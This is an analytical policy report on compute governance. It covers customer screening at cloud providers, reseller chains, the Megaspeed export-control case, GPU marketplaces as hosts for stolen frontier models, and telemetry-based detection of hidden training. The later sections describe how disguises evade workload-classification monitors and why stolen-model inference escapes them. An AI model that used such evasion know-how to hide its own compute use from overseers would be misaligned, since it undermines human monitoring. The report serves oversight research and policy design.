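Screening customers at a cloud provider works much like the checks banks have had to do for decades. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the banks' procedure to rented computing, and the table mostly follows its list. The costs are rough estimates for one corporate customer.

| Check | What the provider learns | What can stay hidden | Cost |
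|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | The company exists and the person signing for it is real | Whom that person works for | A few dollars, mostly automatic |
| Beneficial owners | Who owns or controls the company, according to registers and its own declarations | An owner who acts through someone else | Little for a registry search, thousands of dollars for a real investigation |
| Sanctions lists | Whether a government has already named the company or its owners | Anyone no government has named | Free to search, plus staff time for false matches |
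| Stated purpose | What the customer says it will do | What it will actually do | One question on a form |
| Payment | Which account pays, and that a bank has checked the account holder | Where the account holder got the money | Almost nothing |
| Renewed checks | Changes in owners, directors or use | Changes that the customer doesn't report | Part of the original cost, every year |

The identity check keeps out impostors, but a front company can pass it because the company and its director are real. Whether the provider discovers the state behind the company depends mostly on the ownership check. Under the US Treasury definition that Egan and Heim use, a beneficial owner is anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of a company, directly or indirectly, or who exercises substantial control over it. Indirect stakes are usually calculated by multiplying the percentages at each level of ownership.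 Someone with 60% of a holding company that owns half of the customer has 60% × 50% = 30% of the customer, and is therefore a beneficial owner. Five partners with 20% each are all below the threshold, so only a partner who effectively runs the company would count.

The arithmetic is easy, but the provider needs a source for the ownership percentages. Many public registers contain only what the company itself declared, and a nominee, who holds shares for someone else, will appear there as the owner.

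Sanctions lists help only after a government has named someone. US officials had been investigating the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed since 2024, but it did not appear on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, until November 23, 2026.

A customer's stated purpose is even weaker evidence, because a thief could truthfully say that it wants to run a language model for its own staff. Egan and Heim concede that providers would find such statements hard to verify. Whether they could do so by looking at the workload is a separate question, but they can at least compare the statement with the order. A provider would have reason to question a customer that says it runs a small chatbot but orders 2,000 tightly linked chips.

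Cost is a poor reason to skip these checks on a large tenant. A server of eight B300s rents for about $760,000 a year, so even a $5,000 investigation would cost less than 1% of the first year's rent. Cost is a better reason when a provider rents out single chips by the hour. An H100 rents for $2.95 an hour, so a check that costs a few dollars would use up the revenue from the first hour or two.

### What Egan and Heim proposed

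American cloud providers had no general duty to verify their customers' identities in 2023, and they apparently still don't, because the Commerce Department never finished the rule it proposed in 2024. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to impose such a duty, but only for customers using very large amounts of computing power.

Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold of about as many operations as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Above that, a provider would have to identify the customer and its owners, check their details against government registries, keep records, and report anyone who fitted a high-risk profile. They chose total operations as the measure because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations without looking at the customer's data.

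The proposal is about training, and Egan and Heim explicitly leave inference aside. It would be unfair to criticise them for missing a small user of a stolen model, but the size of the gap is instructive. A common estimate for GPT-4's training is 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Eight B300s can perform at most 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so one server would reach the threshold after

*2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (1.2 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds*

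or more than five years of running flat out. If the provider counted 16-bit operations, it would take over thirty years. The 143 servers that a thousand busy agents need would get there in somewhere between two weeks and three months. A provider that only counts chip-hours can't tell training from inference, so the scheme might catch a large inference fleet by accident.

Lowering the threshold would lead providers to report many legitimate customers. The high-risk profile includes unclear funding, directors with ties to a country of concern, and large data flows to or from such a country. About half of Malaysia's data center capacity may serve the Chinese market, so these signs could fit half of the customers there. If one customer in 10,000 were a front for a thief, providers would have to report about 5,000 customers to have a good chance of including it.

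### What happened when banks had to ask

Banking history suggests that a duty to ask who customers are does little until someone enforces it. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, reports from banks rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive.

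Enforcement made customer checks expensive for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022. They expect checks by computing providers to cost much less because their scheme would cover a handful of customers at a few large companies. That argument depends on the scheme's high threshold and would fail if the scheme had to find single servers.

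For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of company-formation agents around the world to ask for anonymous companies. Some of the invented customers looked harmless, while others looked like a corruption or terrorism risk. International standards require the agents to identify a company's real owner, but many of those who replied didn't ask for proper identity documents, and some asked for none. Agents in the well-known tax havens followed the standards more often than agents in the United States and other rich countries.

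The experiment is more than a decade old, and agents who replied encouragingly by email might not have completed the sale. It also concerned setting up companies, not renting servers. Still, a cloud provider that accepts a certificate of incorporation relies partly on the agent who set up the company, and that agent may never have checked anything. The good results from tax havens are encouraging because those jurisdictions had been under heavy foreign pressure to clean up.

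Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of beneficial owners, due to start in 2024, would make it easier to find out who owns a shell company. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register.

### From the chip owner to the final user

Even a provider that identifies its own customer perfectly may be several contracts away from the person using the model. The table shows a long chain of these contracts, though one company often fills two or three of the roles.

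| Link | Records it holds | Legal duty to ask who the user is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner and its suppliers | Serial numbers, invoices, delivery addresses, the buyer's statement of use | Strongest, under US export law |
| Data center landlord | Lease, entry logs, electricity readings | Depends on the host country; Malaysia does not require disclosure of end users |
| Cloud operator | Accounts, payments, login addresses, chip-hours | Due diligence if it serves large restricted customers; otherwise mostly licence conditions and sanctions law |
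| Reseller | Its own customers' names and payments | Usually whatever its contract with the operator requires |
| Tenant | Its staff and its own users | Little beyond sanctions law |
| Final user | What is running and why | None |

Records are scattered even at the top of the supply chain. Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors, server makers and other partners, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains. Individual chips become harder to trace once a manufacturer has built them into servers. But each of these companies ships something, and US export law applies to shipments and transfers. The law's "knowledge" test gives the shipper a reason to ask questions.

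Further down the supply chain, a reseller that lets a customer log in has exported no chip, so it generally has no export licence to lose. Prosecutions have also concentrated on hardware. In a joint statement of November 16, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen people charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, all for alleged semiconductor smuggling.

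Commercial interests make customers even harder to identify. A reseller doesn't want to tell the operator who its customers are, because the operator could offer them a lower price directly. If the reseller is in another country, it may also be able to cite privacy law as a reason to refuse. Suppose that each business asks the next one who its customer is and gets a truthful answer 80% of the time. After four steps, the first business would have the right name only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

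Colocation landlords know the least about who is using the computers they house. A cloud operator owns the servers, creates the accounts and measures the chip-hours, so it can see when a customer logs in and from where. A colocation landlord can see none of this because the tenant runs its own servers and often arranges its own internet connection. The landlord can tell from the electricity meter how much power a tenant uses, whether 20 kilowatts or 70 megawatts, and from the entry logs which technicians came in. If the tenant rents its servers to ten other companies, the landlord has no contract with any of them and may not know that they exist.

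The landlord's one advantage over everyone else is that it can let inspectors into the building or cut off the power without the tenant's cooperation.

### Resellers of American models

A black market in China shows how well a reseller can hide its customers. American developers ban Claude and ChatGPT there, but *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants sell access to them. These resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. They forward each customer's request through accounts registered abroad.

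When someone in China uses a model through a reseller, the developer sees a foreign account that pays its bills. The developer could check that account's documents, owner and bank card and still learn nothing about the person who wrote the prompt, because that person paid the reseller.

Renting servers is a bit different, because one account with a model developer can carry short requests from hundreds of people, whereas someone with a stolen model needs at least a whole server, probably for months. A reseller of whole servers therefore has few enough customers to know them all, if it wants to. But prompts pass through the model developers' own systems, which gives them an advantage most cloud providers lack. If the developers struggle to spot a reseller's hidden customers, a provider that doesn't monitor its machines will presumably do worse.

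### The Megaspeed case

The best-documented attempt to identify a customer in this market concerns Megaspeed, though the case does not involve a stolen model. Megaspeed was a customer of Nvidia and a provider to Alibaba, so people had reason to ask who owned it and who its users were. More than two years after first inspecting one of its data centers, US officials have not publicly settled either question.

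#### Who owned it

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud business. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reports that 7Road's owners include China's central government and several local governments. Thairath Online reports that in 2023, about five months after the first US chip controls, 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also called Alice Huang. She was officially Megaspeed's managing director for its first eight months and continued to describe herself as chief executive.

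By October 2025, Megaspeed was owned on paper by a shell company belonging to its Singaporean director, who lived in Shanghai. Reporters traced the shell company's address to an accounting firm, where staff said they didn't know how to reach him.

If Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary, its purchases of advanced chips would have been illegal without a licence. Nvidia investigated and concluded that Megaspeed's owner and operator had its headquarters outside China and that no shareholder was Chinese. That conclusion may well be accurate as a summary of the register.

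The New York Times learned more by visiting the addresses. The address in shipping records for Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. A human resources manager at the Singapore office said most directors were based in China and most clients were Chinese. A supplier about to sell $2 billion of equipment to a new company could afford to make similar visits.

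C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, later described a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. The finding was still cautious after a year of public scrutiny, which suggests that an ordinary provider could expect to learn little from a registry search.

#### Where the money came from

Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology worth nearly $2 billion. Most came from Aivres, the California subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The United States had blacklisted Inspur in 2023, but Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely as an American company. A search of the blacklist for Speedmatrix and Aivres would have found neither name.

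The New York Times could not establish where Megaspeed got the money. Some of it seems to have come from the prepayments from Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, which took a claim on Speedmatrix's equipment in June 2024, the month the shipments began.

*Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, December 1, 2026) gives more detail from a Reuters review of internal records covering about $13.3 billion of deals in 2024 and 2025. Apex appears often, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for computing capacity through 2028. The total may count some money more than once because it combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions.

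About $300 million of the agreements were for cloud services between Megaspeed's own Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. Such contracts may have ordinary tax or accounting reasons. They also add a step to tracing the final customer, since a subsidiary asked to name its customer may name the other subsidiary.

Liang notes that Apex's registered address is in Lazada One, a Singapore building that Alibaba and its online shopping subsidiary lease. Anyone who saw Apex's name on a payment could have linked it to Alibaba within minutes, so in this case the payment records were far more informative than the share register. But only the parties to the deals and their banks could see those records.

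#### The two investigations

The joint American statement gives the official US timeline. The 2024 investigation began after the Commerce Department's own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025, the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected its premises and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

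The New York Times also reports an earlier inspection, in September 2024, when a BIS official found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes at Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia. This worried the Americans because some companies show chips to inspectors and then ship them elsewhere. When the newspaper asked in October 2025, Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but gave no reason. In the published comments, Nvidia didn't mention the "no sell" list. It said its employees had visited Megaspeed that same week and found no evidence of diversion.

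It is unclear how hard the US government pursued the case after that. Unnamed officials allege that the Commerce Department paused its work later in 2025 at the Justice Department's request, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

Singapore is investigating a different offence, possible false declarations about server purchases. It doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Its police can prosecute someone for lying in Singapore about a server, but they have no general duty to find out who uses that server in Malaysia.

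On November 12, 2026, the ministry announced that it did not have enough evidence against Huang. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that Singapore had asked for information about the American server maker Supermicro in 2025 and received little.

#### What is established

Politicians have sometimes gone well beyond the evidence. In an October 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, US senator Cotton (2025) called Megaspeed "yet another case of diversion of American advanced chips to China", although the newspaper report that prompted his letter had said US officials had no conclusive evidence of that. As Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, the Entity List rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion but does not state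 that any took place.

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese company with state owners | Established from company records |
| It imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware | Established from customs data |
| It provided computing to Chinese companies | Well supported; US rules generally allowed this at the time |
| People in China still control it | Unresolved; C4ADS finds possible ties, while Nvidia found no Chinese shareholders |
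| It sent chips to China | US officials suspect it but have published no proof; Megaspeed says it complied with the law |
| Huang made false declarations in Singapore | Insufficient evidence, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs |

Neither country had announced charges against Megaspeed by the start of December.

The strongest public sign of diversion comes from a Bloomberg investigation, cited by Tom's Hardware, that found gaps between the chips Megaspeed had imported and the data center capacity it had declared. Thairath Online puts Megaspeed's imports through November 2025 at about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. At up to 2 kilowatts each, these would need more than 200 megawatts. Smuggling would explain the gaps, but so would storing the chips until the data centers were finished.

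### How the checks could improve

BIS could require operators to accept a reseller only if it identified its own customers, kept the records and demanded the same of anyone it sublet to. Egan and Heim similarly suggest that providers investigate sublessors where relevant. In Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries where shipments of advanced chips now generally need a licence, BIS could write this duty into the licences without a new law. That would cover only operators that buy new chips. The duty also wouldn't make the information more reliable, because if a reseller accepts a false name, every company above it gets the same false name.

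Auditors could catch some of these errors. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Done properly, this could settle whether the chips are still there. But one announced visit is not enough. Tom's Hardware mentions an accusation that DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips elsewhere.

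Counting chips doesn't identify their users either. To identify them, an auditor would have to visit a random sample of customers. The visits would cost little compared with the rent on the chips, and they would be awkward for a front company with no staff. A state can afford to staff an office, but it would have to do so for every front company and find people who could talk convincingly about the business.

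Reports on large users would help governments more than they would help providers. An official who receives reports from twenty operators can notice that one person is behind five tenants, and can compare the names with intelligence that no provider has. But some customers could stay below the reporting threshold. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some depositors responded by splitting up their cash, which Congress later made a crime. An inference fleet is easy to split because the replicas don't need to exchange data, and a small intelligence unit with one server would be below any practical threshold even without splitting.

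Shared alerts between providers would make splitting harder. If one provider closed an account because the owner had lied, the others could refuse the same owner under a different company name. The alert would have to arrive quickly, since a tenant can move a model to a new provider within hours. Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict this sharing between rivals and recommend official guidance on what providers may share.

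A mistaken alert could cut a start-up with Chinese founders off from every provider at once because of one clerk's suspicion, so the start-up would need a quick way to appeal. Alerts also depend on somebody noticing a problem, and a front company that pays on time and attracts no complaints gives providers no reason to issue one.

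## Can GPU marketplaces host a stolen model?

A frontier model can run on hardware from a GPU marketplace, but only on the whole servers that data centers list there. Each home computer on offer has too little memory, and linking dozens of them over the internet makes a large model extremely slow and would give pieces of a secret file to dozens of strangers.

### How the marketplaces work

A GPU marketplace is a website or network where owners rent out their graphics cards. An owner may be a gamer with one PC or a company with spare servers.

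Vast.ai, an American company, runs a fairly conventional marketplace. According to its page *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, owners pass an identity check, sign a hosting agreement, install the company's software and set their own prices. Renters pick a machine and run whatever software they choose. According to *For Neoclouds*, a Vast.ai page for small cloud companies, owners get 75% of the revenue. Vast.ai presumably keeps the rest.

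Akash Network matches renters with providers on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The renter publishes a signed request that lists the software, the hardware it needs and a maximum price. Providers bid, and the winner downloads the software and runs it. The renter pays into an escrow account, which pays the provider about every six seconds (Akash Network's *Core Concepts*). Renters can pay by credit card, and the network converts the money into its own token (Akash Network's *Architectural Overview*).

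Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised AI, has pooled other people's GPUs for its own projects, for which it chose the models and handed out the work. Anyone could contribute to its 2025 project without a waiting list or permission, according to its *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025).

Many of the checks that these services describe cover the machines' owners and hardware rather than the renters. For its "secure cloud" data centers, Vast.ai documents the provider's identity, ownership and source of funds (*Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*). A "verified" machine on Vast.ai is one that has passed automated tests of health and performance (*Understanding Verification*). On Akash, auditors confirm a provider's hardware, and anyone on the network can act as an auditor. The emphasis makes commercial sense because renters worry about paying for a broken or fake GPU.

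Some marketplaces also collect identity documents from users. Clore.ai's *Privacy Policy*, for instance, mentions proof of address, selfies and enforcing customer screening rules.

### How many chips they have

At one point in late 2024, Akash Network had 645 GPUs from 73 providers, of which 427 were in use. The 218 free GPUs averaged three per provider, so a renter would have found few complete eight-GPU servers. In 2025 Akash Network reported more than 1,000 GPUs and an average utilisation of 60%, which would leave about 400 free. Neither count separates data-center accelerators from gaming cards.

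Spending is also small. *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026) puts total spending on Akash computing since its launch at just over $5 million. Running a thousand busy agents for a year would cost about twenty times that.

Prime Intellect published a better breakdown by chip. Its 2025 project attracted 1,253 GPUs in three days, according to its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025). The table shows how many copies of a 2 TB model they could have held, assuming that all the remaining GPUs had 24 GB each, like the RTX 3090 and 4090 gaming cards among them.

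| Chips | Number | Total memory | Copies of a 2 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s, in servers of eight | 392 | 55 TB | 24 |
| H100s, in servers of eight | 344 | 28 TB | 10 |
| Others, including gaming cards | 517 | 12 TB | 6 |

Data-center accelerators made up 59% of the chips and 87% of the memory. The number of usable copies would be lower, because each copy needs several servers close together and these servers were spread around the world. People who lend a server to a research project for three days may also not want to rent it to a stranger for a year.

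Even a chip that is normally for rent may be unavailable. In spring 2026, the whole market for short-term rentals was sold out, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

### The delay on every token

A 2 TB model would need at least 84 RTX 4090s, which have 24 GB of memory each, or 63 of the newer RTX 5090s, which have 32 GB each. These gaming cards could be cheaper than a server of eight B300s, which costs $760,000. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a price of $0.56 an hour for each GPU. At that price, 63 cards cost about $309,000 a year.

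Getting the cards to work together is difficult. One of the two ways to split a model is tensor parallelism, in which every machine holds a slice of every layer and the machines must combine their results within each layer. A model with 93 layers, like Kimi K3, therefore needs at least 93 exchanges per token. If each exchange takes 100 milliseconds, a common delay between continents, one token takes more than nine seconds.

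In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a block of consecutive layers. It does its share of the work and passes a small package of numbers to the next machine, and the last one sends the new token back to the first. Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) concludes that this is the only practical way to run very large models over public networks. The delay is still considerable:

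*time per token = number of machines × delay per link + computing time*

The table gives the highest possible speed for one answer, assuming computation takes no time. The 10 ms column matches the average delay that *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports between machines in separate data centers.

| Hardware for a 2 TB model | Machines | Tokens per second at 10 ms | Tokens per second at 100 ms |
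|---|---|---|---|
| Servers of eight H200s | 2 | 50 | 5 |
| Servers of eight H100s | 4 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Single RTX 5090s | 63 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Single RTX 4090s | 84 | 1.2 | 0.12 |

On the RTX 4090s, a thousand-token answer would take 14 minutes at best, or well over two hours with 100 ms links. The chain can work on many answers at once, so its total output could be respectable. But Prime Intellect calculates that adding machines raises total output only if computing a token takes longer than crossing a link. On public networks, computing a token often takes less than 20 ms, and crossing a link takes longer.

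A whole server avoids these problems, even if it is far away. The user waits for the network once per answer instead of dozens of times per token. *WANSpec* (2026) analyses more than 900,000 measurements from Amazon's cloud and finds that requests could spend longer waiting in a data center's queue than traveling between continents.

### From Petals to 2026

Petals, a project begun in 2022, showed that volunteers could run a very large model together. The user's computer finds a chain of servers that between them hold every layer of the model (*Petals* (2022)). Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues tested Petals with BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023)). Fourteen small servers in Europe and North America, most with gaming or workstation cards, produced 0.83 tokens per second for one user.

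They also ran BLOOM on three A100s. It produced only 2.46 tokens per second when the chips were in one server, and half that, 1.23, when they were in separate servers with a 100 ms round trip between them. Bandwidth mattered much less than latency for a single user. When they ran the smaller Llama 2 on three older chips, cutting the connection from 1 gigabit per second to 100 megabits per second made almost no difference to its speed.

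Later systems use the hardware better, though mostly on smaller models. Tong and colleagues ran the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on five RTX 5090s and two RTX 4090s. Their software, Parallax, completed at most 0.43 requests per second, or about 1,500 an hour. They report an average wait of 37.6 milliseconds in one test but almost certainly mean seconds, because a full answer needs hundreds of trips across links with a 10-millisecond delay.

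In April 2026 Chen and colleagues reported running a 30-billion-parameter model on three RTX 5090s, with the links slowed to 20 megabits per second. The system produced 67 tokens per second across 32 simultaneous requests, so each got about two tokens per second. The total was 1.76 times Petals' speed on the same hardware. Chen and colleagues recommend such systems for offline work, such as processing large sets of documents.

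Speculative decoding can produce several tokens from each trip along the chain. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts *k* guesses, the network delay occurs once instead of *k* times. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups of up to 2.6 times, but the tests used models with 8 billion parameters on data-center chips with links of 100 gigabits per second.

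Chen and colleagues, however, found that their software did better without speculative decoding at 500 megabits per second and below, because the extra guesses added so much data. They were handling 32 requests at once, so a single user, who sends far less data, might still benefit. Even with four accepted tokens per trip, the 84 RTX 4090s would produce fewer than five tokens per second over 10 ms links.

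The largest model in these experiments was DeepSeek's R1, which is about a quarter the size of Kimi K3. Prime Intellect's 2025 project could run R1 on one server with eight H200s or split it between two servers with eight A100s or H100s each. It is unclear how often the project split the model, since the announcement's sample configuration allows only the single server.

Gaming cards are thus a reasonable choice for models of up to perhaps 70 billion parameters, if slow answers are acceptable. A state has little reason to steal a model that small, because it can download good ones for free. A chain of home computers would be far too slow for hacking agents. At 1.2 tokens per second, an agent would need more than four and a half hours to write 20,000 tokens.

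A small intelligence unit could still rent the one B300 server it needs through a marketplace if a data center had listed one, much as it could from an ordinary cloud provider.

### What the owners could see

Anyone who controls a computer can usually inspect what it is running. Vast.ai's *Security FAQ* explains that software barriers separate its customers from one another. Protection against the provider ranges from extensive security at the best data centers to "less formal" measures at individual hosts.

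Researchers have mostly worked on speed rather than privacy. Borzunov and colleagues acknowledge data privacy on other people's machines as a limitation, and *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that several later systems don't treat privacy as a primary goal either. This puts only the user's text at risk when the model is public, but the owner of a whole server could copy a stolen model's weights and sell them, publish them or hand them to the original developer.

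In a chain of 84 cards, each owner holds about 1% of the model, which is useless on its own. But a skilled owner might be able to reconstruct some of the conversation from the numbers that pass through their machine. The risk grows with the number of owners. If each has a 1% chance of looking closely, the chance that at least one does is 57% (1 − 0.99⁸⁴). Encrypted execution could hide the weights and text from the owners, but gaming cards don't support it.

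The same arithmetic applies to breakdowns. If each machine works 99% of the time, all 84 work at once only 43% of the time. A Vast.ai host can withdraw an offer at any time. Existing contracts still run to their agreed end, but a power cut can shut down a home computer before then.

Petals keeps a record on the user's computer of what it sent to each server, so that a replacement can catch up if a server fails. Parallax assigns the failed machine's layers to other machines. Both methods work well for a public model, but a thief would have to give a piece of the stolen file to another stranger after each failure, or to spare machines in advance. Sending 24 GB to a new machine over a 100-megabit connection takes 32 minutes.

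Akash poses another problem for a thief because its hardware requests are public and signed. Investigators could later see an account's requests, including the time, the kind of hardware and the price offered. They would still have to connect the account to a person.

### Whom regulators could reach

The matching company is the easiest target if it is legally registered somewhere. In *Vast.ai*, a machine-learning forum thread, a company representative says Vast.ai is a Delaware corporation registered in California, has an American bank account and uses Stripe to process card payments. It must therefore obey US sanctions and the ban on helping certain foreign military-intelligence bodies. The customer-identification rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would probably have covered it too.

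A blockchain network is harder to regulate because no single company matches renters with providers. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the self-running code of Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency. Regulators can still act against the people and companies around the code. On Akash, that could include whoever processes the card payments and the providers who run the software. A renter who pays in tokens avoids the card company but often has to get the tokens from an exchange that checks its customers.

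Regulators could mostly ignore the owners of gaming cards, because their machines run frontier models so poorly. These owners are too numerous and scattered to supervise one by one, and the November 2026 rule doesn't help much, because 84 RTX 4090s come to about 444,000 TPP, or 4% of its threshold. Regulators could instead require marketplaces to identify anyone who rents a whole data-center server for more than a few days. Vast.ai already asks the data centers in its secure cloud about their owners and funds, so it would only have to ask the customers who rent the largest machines similar questions.

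## Can a provider tell what the customer is running?

A cloud provider can usually tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, without reading any of the customer's data. To find out whether the model is stolen, the provider would have to examine the weights or the model's answers, which providers generally promise their customers not to do.

### What the provider sees

Providers measure hardware use to bill customers and keep the machines working. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with large and small providers, and found that providers already collect most of the data that would help classify a customer's work. The table compares how six signals look for a large training run and for inference. The chip-hours for training come from the paper's example of 60,000 H100s running for 90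 days.

| Signal | Large training run | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | Often tens of thousands of chips on one fast network | 8 to 32 chips per replica of a 2 TB model |
| Chip-hours | About 130 million | About 70,000 a year for one server of eight |
| Job length | Weeks or months, then it ends | As long as the customer wants answers |
| Power draw | High, with a dip about once a second | Rises and falls with the requests |
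| Traffic between chips | Heavy, regular exchanges across the whole cluster | Mostly within each replica |
| Traffic to the internet | Little during the run | A steady trickle of prompts and answers |

A customer can't hide the size of its order or the hours on its bill. It can change its power draw and network traffic, but Heim and colleagues expect that to waste a lot of computing.

Training stands out because every step has the same parts. In each one, the chips process a batch of text, work out how to correct each weight, and then update the weights. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much arithmetic as processing the text, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). The chips draw about 30% less power while they combine their corrections between steps, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson,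 Baker and Graham, 2026).

Inference requests arrive at different times and vary in length, so the servers' power use peaks at different times. In training, all the chips peak together, and data center operators have to plan for the difference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3% of the power capacity to spare, while inference left about 21%.

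A provider can rule out some activities from the invoice alone. For example, a single server of eight chips is too small to train a frontier model from scratch, but it can handle most other uses of AI, including running a stolen model for a small intelligence unit.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Heim and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95% for classifiers trained on data from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. They describe the task as "distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures". The classifiers' ability to separate AI from other kinds of computing could not have been tested with that data, although the description can sound as if it was.

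*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes 3,430 labelled jobs, each of which trained a neural network. The task was to identify which of 26 network designs, from ten families, a job was training, using about a minute of readings from seven sensors on each chip, including power, temperature and memory use. The paper's best classifier was right 93% of the time on readings from the middle of a job. The best result on the first minute was lower, at 83%, perhaps because many jobs start by loading data in much the same way. The 95% figure comes from later work on the same dataset.

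These results are evidence that different designs leave different traces during training. They don't show whether a provider can tell training from inference, because the labelled jobs included no inference. Nobody tried to disguise a job. The hardware was old, with two V100 chips per server, and the language models were BERT and a smaller version of it, both tiny by current standards.

Heim and colleagues are cautious about the figure too. Researchers ran most of the labelled jobs themselves, so the software probably varied less than real customers' software does. They add that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a provider has to report the customers it flags to a regulator.

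*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) slightly overstates the figure, describing it as accuracy in "identifying AI training". The paper is more useful for its ratings of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. Ansari considers billing records and rough power monitoring ready to use, as well as workload classification when customers cooperate. He thinks classification that can withstand disguise needs more engineering, and that counting operations securely on the chip itself still needs research. As of April 2026, he knew of no systematic test against deliberate disguise and no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Three papers have since supplied both, at least under laboratory conditions.

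### Tests from 2026

Rahman and Tajdari used the sensors built into Nvidia chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and a few other readings once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

A probe on the power cable gives a much finer signal. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current into a single H200 ten million times a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work, even for language models it had not seen. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise. Memory speed probably limits that stage, so the arithmetic units do less and the power signal briefly goes quiet.

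Kimpson and colleagues studied a power meter for a whole facility, which regulators could install more easily than a probe on every chip. They had no measurements from a real data center, so they simulated one. Their detector follows the rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down.

| Study | Material | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | As low as 43% detected, if the disguise was new to the classifier |
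| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | 87% of runs detected within a day |

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28% to 69%. In a small experiment, the disguise that best evaded Kimpson and colleagues' detector needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. A developer hiding a frontier training run might find that overhead prohibitive, although nobody has measured it at that scale.

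All these disguises were meant to make training look like something else, such as inference or cryptocurrency mining. A state that runs a stolen model doesn't need such a disguise, because it is doing inference. Better detectors of hidden training will therefore do little to expose it.

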